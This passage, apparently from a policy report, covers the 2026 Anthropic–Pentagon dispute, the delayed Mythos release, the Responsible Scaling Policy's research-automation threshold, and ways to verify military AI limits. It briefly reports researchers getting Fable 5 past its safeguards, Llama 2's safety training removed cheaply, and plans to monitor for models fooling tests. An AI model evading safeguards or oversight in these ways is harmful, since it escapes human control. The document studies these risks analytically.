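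Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He considers such surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. He objects to autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable. He thinks they may eventually be critical to national defence, and Anthropic offered to help make them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. The limit on autonomous weapons was therefore meant to last only until the models and the safeguards around them were good enough.

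The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its safeguards on Claude. It threatened to stop using Claude, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to force the change under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since the label treated Claude as a danger and use of the Act treated it as essential. On 26 February he refused to remove the safeguards. The next day, Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly ordered the label, and President Trump announced that all federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products.

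A day later the United States attacked Iran, using a targeting system with Claude built in. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company. But it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the court case.

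#### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is that voters elect a president, not Anthropic, to make military decisions. Judge Gregory Katsas later accepted this argument in an appeals court ruling, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This is a practical concern for commanders, who have good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order halfway through an operation.

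Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and was excluding only two broad kinds of use. If the Pentagon disliked those terms, it could choose another supplier, and Anthropic would help with the transition. The distinction between excluding kinds of use and objecting to particular operations may have been less clear in practice, because the court also described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way.

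Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But a government can change its intentions at any time, whereas it needs the supplier's consent to change a contract. A requirement that use be "lawful" also restricts autonomous weapons only loosely, since the Pentagon's own directive allows them and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

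Elected officials should decide which weapons a country has, but this does not oblige any particular company to build them. A military contractor can turn down work without taking over the government's role, as long as the government can hire another company. The argument against Anthropic would be much stronger if Claude were the only model that could do the job, because its refusal would then be a veto.

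#### In court

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had applied the supply chain risk label under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August, calling the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" and finding that they were unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but not to turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company.

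On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other label, by two votes to one. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company had argued for more regulation of AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, particularly on behalf of hostile states, and did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

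On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The label stands unless the court reverses the decision, regardless of what happens to Lin's ruling in California.

#### What the refusal changed

The Pentagon found other suppliers before the court cases had ended. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and it expected to move the rest by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

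The new suppliers presumably accepted the "any lawful use" condition, because the Pentagon had said it would contract only with companies that did. They could still have negotiated other assurances within that condition. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal therefore limited the Pentagon's use of Claude but not its use of other AI systems. Replacing Claude took about seven months, and American forces kept using it during the war. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Other companies will remember that risk when the Pentagon asks them for the same terms.

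Later suppliers will also find it harder to enforce a limit after delivery. In June, a presidential memo barred companies from disabling, degrading or modifying a model without the government's approval if American forces depend on it. A company can still refuse to sign a contract, but it may not be able to withdraw a model after learning how an army uses it. Constantin notes that European companies would also have to rely on their contracts, because the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

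### Delaying a release

In April, Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic feared that attackers would use it to find and exploit more. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected companies and other organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software first.

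Outsiders disagreed about how dangerous Mythos was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that its ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better it had become at finding them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised Anthropic for releasing too little detail for anyone to check.

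#### What the delay bought

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first weeks of the project. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Large companies like these gained the most because they could assign their own engineers to repair their code.

The delay did much less for open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the results shrank at each step:

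| Step | Flaws by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Experts had checked it | 1,752 |
| The experts confirmed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported a serious flaw to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that maintainers asked to receive before experts had checked them. If experts confirmed the remaining flaws at the same rate, Mythos had found nearly 3,900 serious ones, and the maintainers had fixed about 2% of them. Anthropic points out that many of the reports were recent and that it may have missed some repairs. But several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked the company to slow down. Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, so a few more weeks of searching would mostly have added to the number waiting to be fixed.

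On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. Eighteen days later it released one, Claude Fable 5. Software developers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, so developers told of a flaw on 22 May would have had until 20 August, ten weeks after the release.

Anthropic responded by limiting what the public could do with the model. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a few trusted partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers block requests that could help a hacker, and a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also block many harmless requests. The company had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, so the delay gave it time to build them and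 gave its partners time to fix software.

#### The government's own delay

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

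In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new models across the industry. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested several weaker models and found that they could reproduce the exploit. If so, the suspension kept little from attackers. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models so that officials could test them before release.

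In February the government threatened Anthropic for keeping restrictions on Claude, and in June it suspended a Claude model because the model's restrictions were too easy to get around. The two positions are compatible if the government wants full use of AI for its own forces and tighter limits for everyone else. The June order worked much faster than any company policy could, but it applied only to Anthropic, so other models with similar abilities remained available.

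A delay like this can limit the public's access to a model without limiting the company or its government. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public, and a company can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was also a decision about a product.

### Reaching a threshold without halting

Anthropic's safety policy used to come closer to setting a stopping point. According to Semafor, the company would stop training models that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain that they would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms.

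Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy therefore now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals do not.

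Anthropic's limits on military use were easier to keep than its pledge to pause training, because a company that refuses one customer can still sell to everyone else and improve its models. If it stops training, it may fall behind in all of its business.

#### The threshold

The threshold that matters most for the military balance concerns AI that automates research. The policy warns that very fast progress in fields such as weapons development, robotics and AI itself could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. Under the version of the policy that took effect in July, its models reach the threshold in either of two situations:

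- They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost no more than about five times as high.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would have without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automated research explains much of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, which multiplies effective computing power by 9. A company that doubled this rate would multiply its effective computing power by 81 (9 × 9) in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because experiments also need chips and time.

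On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. The company said its judgement was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. An early warning should work this way, but outsiders cannot check a company's expectations as easily as they can check a finished model.

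#### METR's assessment

Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup.

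This seems to describe the doubling in Anthropic's policy as having already happened. But METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where success is easy to judge, while the policy refers to AI's abilities as a whole. A model could improve twice as fast at writing programs that pass a test and much more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing. Anthropic could therefore reasonably say that it had not yet observed the full doubling.

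In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. In November, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had also understated the acceleration. These criticisms support the case for outside review, because a company has an incentive to underestimate a risk that its own policy would require it to address.

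#### What happened at the threshold

The July policy does not require Anthropic to stop or slow its research at this point. The company plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development activities and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by the models themselves;
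- test systematically whether Claude behaves as intended, and whether the tests themselves can be fooled;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish risk reports, with at least one outside review.

These precautions are useful, especially since AI may by then be doing much of the research people use to judge its safety. But the company could take all of them and still train its next model as fast as before.

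The policy recommends more for the whole industry. A developer at the threshold should make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a powerful state or a job at the company. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. A developer that took this standard seriously and could not meet it would have to pause or accept a risk it had called too high. Anthropic has not promised to meet the standard if other developers do not.

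There is no sign that development slowed, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same month. The threshold still had some value because it gave governments and investors a public warning they might not otherwise have received. The warning could also spur rivals on.

### How long one company's limit lasts

When one company withholds something, the effect lasts until another company supplies a good enough substitute. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its closest rival and stops training for a year. The rival catches up after three months, so the pause delays the world's most advanced AI by at most three months. By the end of the year, the developer that stopped is about nine months behind.

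If the leading American companies stopped together and Chinese developers were nine months behind them, the delay could last up to nine months. This assumes the Chinese developers keep the same pace. They might slow down without American models to learn from, or speed up if they hired researchers who had left the paused companies.

A company's refusal to allow a military use may have even less effect, because an armed force does not always need the best model. A drone that only needs to recognise a tank may work well enough with a model from the second-best supplier, or with an older one that anyone can download. Even if every leading American company refused, the government could develop its own software or try to compel a company to help. A refusal would matter most for tasks that only the newest models could do, and only until other models caught up.

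Delaying a release can be worthwhile even if rivals soon catch up, provided the company uses the time for work with lasting benefits. Mozilla's 271 repairs protect Firefox users against other companies' models as well as Anthropic's. Repairing software is only a small part of an army's defense against AI, but it could help protect the army's communications and weapons from hackers.

Anthropic's policy also includes commitments that apply only when the company is confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations. Such a conditional promise suits an assurance game, but it would have no effect if every company waited for another to go first. A rival's own safety report may be weak evidence that it is complying, given how often METR has found fault with Anthropic's.

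## Agreeing on a limit and checking that it is kept

Rival governments have even less reason than rival companies to take each other's word. The Soviet Union and the United States distrusted each other throughout the Cold War but still agreed on several nuclear limits, largely because each could check from outside whether the other was keeping them. A limit on military AI would need a similar way to check compliance.

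### How governments checked nuclear limits

In September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust. Chemists found that it came from a plutonium bomb, which is how the United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads debris over thousands of kilometres, so the 1963 test ban needed no inspectors.

Underground tests were harder to check. Seismometers detect the shock, but a small explosion can look like a small earthquake, and setting off an explosion in a large cavity can weaken the shock by a factor of up to about 70. The United States wanted to visit suspicious sites at least seven times a year. The Soviet Union, which regarded such visits as spying, offered two or three. The two countries left underground tests out of the treaty and continued them.

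From the 1970s, satellites made it possible to limit missiles. The treaties counted launchers, because a satellite can photograph a silo but not a spare missile in a shed. Satellite photographs also could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never formally took effect, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. When the United States later scrapped B-52 bombers under another treaty, it cut them into pieces and left them in the desert for 90 days so that satellites could count them.

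### Why AI is harder to inspect

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that a technology is easier to limit if inspectors can tell its military and civilian versions apart and if inspecting it does not expose other secrets. A missile silo does well on both counts because it has no civilian use and a satellite photograph does not reveal how the missile works. When later treaties let inspectors count the warheads on a missile, the host country covered the warheads to hide their design.

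AI does badly on the first property because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting system, and the same model can count ships in satellite photographs for an insurer or a navy. An inspector can see that a drone carrying explosives is a weapon, but not whether it needs a pilot.

Inspection could also expose secrets, since a data centre may hold customers' records, a company's research and an army's plans. The model can fit on a portable hard drive, so an inspector with too much access could leave with the technology the agreement was meant to control.

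AI hardware is easier to inspect than software. Frontier models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and those chips sit in large buildings with heavy power lines. Counting the chips reveals much less about a project than reading the data they store. Governments could therefore check the size of an AI project much more easily than its purpose.

### Tools for checking AI

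#### Tracking chips

A registry could record each advanced chip from the factory to its current owner, and the chip's response time could help confirm its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a coded question and gets the right answer 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. Its owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem nearer without extracting the secret code from the chip.

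Tracking chips shows where they are, but not who is using them or for what. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026. Chips also go missing. A news item accompanying EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) cites a broadcaster's report that at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies through a single network. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 240,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ calculations in about three hours.

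A registry that tracks chips is probably the tool closest to being ready. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips. But a complete registry would have to include Huawei's chips, which only China can count, and China has reason to distrust it because Washington wants to track chips mainly to keep them out of China. In 2025, Chinese regulators also summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in one of its products.

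#### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, compare their serial numbers with the registry and examine the cables between them. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data. If the cables are too slow for that, the centre is probably set up to run finished models instead.

Inspectors who visit declared data centres to count chips would miss undeclared sites and learn little about what the chips are doing. Governments could begin counting within months of agreeing on access, because the work resembles an ordinary audit. Military data centres would be much harder to inspect. An army might let inspectors see sealed cabinets and cables but not the software. They could then confirm how much computing power it had, but would learn nothing about its weapons.

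#### Watching from outside

Satellites can photograph data centres under construction, and infrared cameras can detect their waste heat once they are running. Electricity use also gives an estimate of their size, because an H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts.

The table shows how large a secret site would have to be to exceed various compute caps within six months. It uses the same speed per chip as the earlier estimates for small groups of chips.

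| Cap on training (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power | American homes that use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.22 megawatts | 180 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 2.2 megawatts | 1,800 |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 22 megawatts | 18,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 220 megawatts | 180,000 |

A satellite would easily find the largest of these sites and probably never find the smallest, so the strictest caps are the hardest to check. Checking also gets harder as algorithms improve and governments have to lower the cap, because each tenfold cut makes the site they have to find ten times smaller.

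Monitoring from outside needs nobody's permission and is already in use. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of individual data centres partly from satellite images. But these images do not show whether the chips inside are training a model or running one, and a government could hide a medium-sized site inside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

#### Checking how a model was trained

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check what a developer did with its chips. During training, the chips would regularly record a fingerprint of the unfinished model. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, including the data. The inspectors would repeat some randomly chosen steps and see whether the results matched the fingerprints.

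The inspectors would need to repeat only a random sample of the steps. If a developer had falsified 1% of all steps, checking 300 at random would find at least one falsified step with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 10,000 steps in all, the inspectors would redo 3% of the work.

This check could show that a model was trained with the declared data and amount of compute. It would miss training on chips that do not record fingerprints, and any changes the developer made to the model later. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). Retraining a model of 50 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of military text would therefore take about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Sixteen H100 chips could do this in about 80 minutes, and MIRI's draft agreement would leave that number of chips unmonitored.

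It is also the least developed of these tools. Researchers have tried parts of it on small language models, but repeating a calculation on different chips can give slightly different results, so a harmless mismatch is hard to tell from cheating. The inspectors would also need to see the training data, unless they could use a trusted machine to make the comparison.

The tools are more useful together. If the registry shows that a country received 50,000 chips and inspectors count 40,000, the missing 10,000 would draw about 14 megawatts if they were all running. Analysts could then look for a site using about that much power. They could not use any of the tools to determine whether a person approves a drone's attacks, which is closer to what the United States and China have been discussing.

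### What the United States and China have agreed

The record of agreed limits begins in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says this took a year of grinding diplomacy. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack or advise its president.

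When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two delegations had a broader discussion about AI guardrails. They planned a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of this lead. Chinese analysts had expected the leaders to discuss communication channels on military AI, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Could military AI use be agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet*. The protocol was easier to discuss than the two governments' own weapons because it dealt with a threat to both of them.

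On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Xi visited Washington that week, and both governments then announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese statement quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) added that "AI must be kept under human control".

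Economic officials have led these talks. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. Trade officials may be good contacts if a commercial model gets out of control, but probably not if a drone approaches a warship.

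Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

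#### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent described the result to CNBC the next day, in remarks that AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries from Reuters. He used three different formulations:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
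- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first covers every military decision, so taken literally it would rule out the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles. The second allows autonomy in minor actions. The third covers only the start of an operation, so a swarm could choose its own targets once somebody had launched it.

Bessent did not define "major". Firing on one truck is presumably minor, but the American operation against the Chinese cargo ship in the spring would have involved only a few aircraft and a boarding party, and it could have caused an international crisis. He did not define "autonomous" either, and governments at the UN talks have spent years disagreeing about that word. Even "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a target every two minutes is involved in each strike.

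Under the third wording, the understanding would probably not have prohibited anything American forces are known to have done in 2026. A president ordered the war with Iran. Several people handled the false report about the Chinese ship, and people decided to act on it.

According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xinhua does not mention military operations or any agreement about them, so the main source for what China accepted is still an American official.

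Trump was vaguer than Bessent. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

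There is also no known way to verify that the understanding is being kept. No satellite can show whether a person or a program ordered an attack. For now, the understanding's value is political. It extends the idea of the 2024 statement from nuclear to conventional war, and it gives each side words to quote if the other appears to let a machine start a conflict. The two presidents can clarify the wording in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

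### Steps short of a limit

Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using that role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

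The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the compact could reach all three. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and they normally need every member's consent, the same rule that let Russia and the United States weaken the UN text on autonomous weapons. The compact's independent checks would be its most valuable part if they applied to armed forces. Governments usually exempt their militaries from AI rules, as the European Union did, so the compact would need to mention military systems explicitly to ensure they are included.

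Specialists also recommend confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Lonergan places the US–China dialogue and incident channel in this category because they don't restrain AI development and have no enforcement or verification. CNAS argues that measures against accidents are realistic because they would not hold back military technology much.

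In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed several such measures in another report for CNAS. Countries could share information about how they test military AI, keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, and mark them so that other forces can recognise them. They also suggested rules modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid collisions and to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. That agreement did not limit ships or weapons, and each captain could see whether the other side was following it.

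A similar agreement for drones could require them to keep 500 metres from foreign warships and signal when no pilot is in control. The distance would be easy to check with radar, but the signal would be harder to check because a drone could send a false one.

An incident channel also works only if both sides answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two governments to develop a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular practice alerts would help build that habit and show each side how long the other takes to respond.

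### Those outside an agreement

Even a strict agreement between the United States and China would not bind Russia, other states or armed groups. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that weapons programmes in northern Yemen had used Claude. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen and has attacked ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones.

Claude normally runs on computers operated by Anthropic or its business partners, so the company has a chance to notice such use and close the accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has no such chance when people download the model's parameters and run it on their own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the leading American ones. An engineer who loses access to Claude can switch to one of them and run it privately.

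Safeguards built into an open-weight model are easy to remove. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models using one chip and less than $200 per model. Later models may resist this better, but anyone who has the parameters can keep trying undetected.

The United States and China could still slow outsiders down by denying them the advanced chips needed to train frontier models, since they and a few other countries control the supply. They could also agree not to publish models above a certain capability. China has proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to stop AI from spreading improperly, according to EconoTimes. However, export controls cannot recall models that people have already downloaded.

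Outsiders matter more for some limits than for others. An armed group with a good chatbot might build better drones, but it could not find and destroy a superpower's submarines. The great powers could therefore agree to protect each other's second strike even if many others stayed out. A ban on autonomous drones would be harder to keep, because armies fighting militias that had such drones would want their own.

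### Three designs for an agreement

A government that wants a limit can ban a use of AI, cap its capability, or promise to pause when the AI reaches a threshold. The table compares an example of each.

| Design | Example | What parties have to check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | No AI system may order a nuclear launch | Who or what made a decision | A breach may be visible only afterwards |
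| Cap on capability | No training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips, data centres and power | Parties give up civilian benefits as well |
| Triggered pause | Large training runs stop once AI doubles the pace of AI research | Whether the trigger has occurred, then whether everyone has stopped | The leader holds the evidence and has the most to lose |

#### A ban on a use

A ban on a use is the easiest kind of limit to accept, because everyone keeps the technology, but it is also the hardest to verify. The ban in the example may hold anyway, since few leaders want to give a machine the power to destroy their country. A ban on autonomous drones lacks this advantage, because an army losing a war would gain by breaking it.

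Records could make such a ban somewhat easier to check. Each army could log who approved every attack and send its rival a digital fingerprint of the log each day. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal what the log said, but an edited log would no longer match it. After a disputed strike, the army could show its rival that day's log and prove that nobody had altered it since the fingerprint was sent. The army could still have logged a false name originally, or it could refuse to show the log. The method would mostly help a government that had kept its promise and wanted to prove it.

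#### A cap on capability

A cap on training compute is the limit that existing tools can best verify, because outsiders can count chips and data centres. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a cheat would have to hide about 16,000 chips for six months. A stricter cap would prevent more of the dangerous models but would be easier to evade.

A cap would burden hospitals, companies and scientists as well as armies. China and the United States would each object to a cap that favoured the other. Because a cap does not cover small specialised systems, it is better suited to preventing superintelligence and loss of control than to limiting autonomous weapons.

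#### A triggered pause

A pause that starts only at a threshold does not restrict governments when they sign it, and they might sign before they know who will be ahead. Their interests would diverge as they approached the threshold. The leading country would probably see the evidence first, in its own laboratories, and could delay reporting it. To stop a race it was losing, its rival might claim that the threshold had been reached.

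Unlike Anthropic's policy, a treaty could require a pause once AI sped up research enough. But the parties would argue about whether "expected" progress counted or only progress they had already observed.

The countries would also need to be able to check the pause from its first day. If building a chip registry and training inspectors took two years and the warning came one year before the pause, they would spend the first year of the pause relying on each other's word. They could avoid this by starting to count chips now, before agreeing on any cap or trigger. A count would not limit anyone's research, but it would require each government to reveal how much computing power it has, which China may not want to do while it is far behind.
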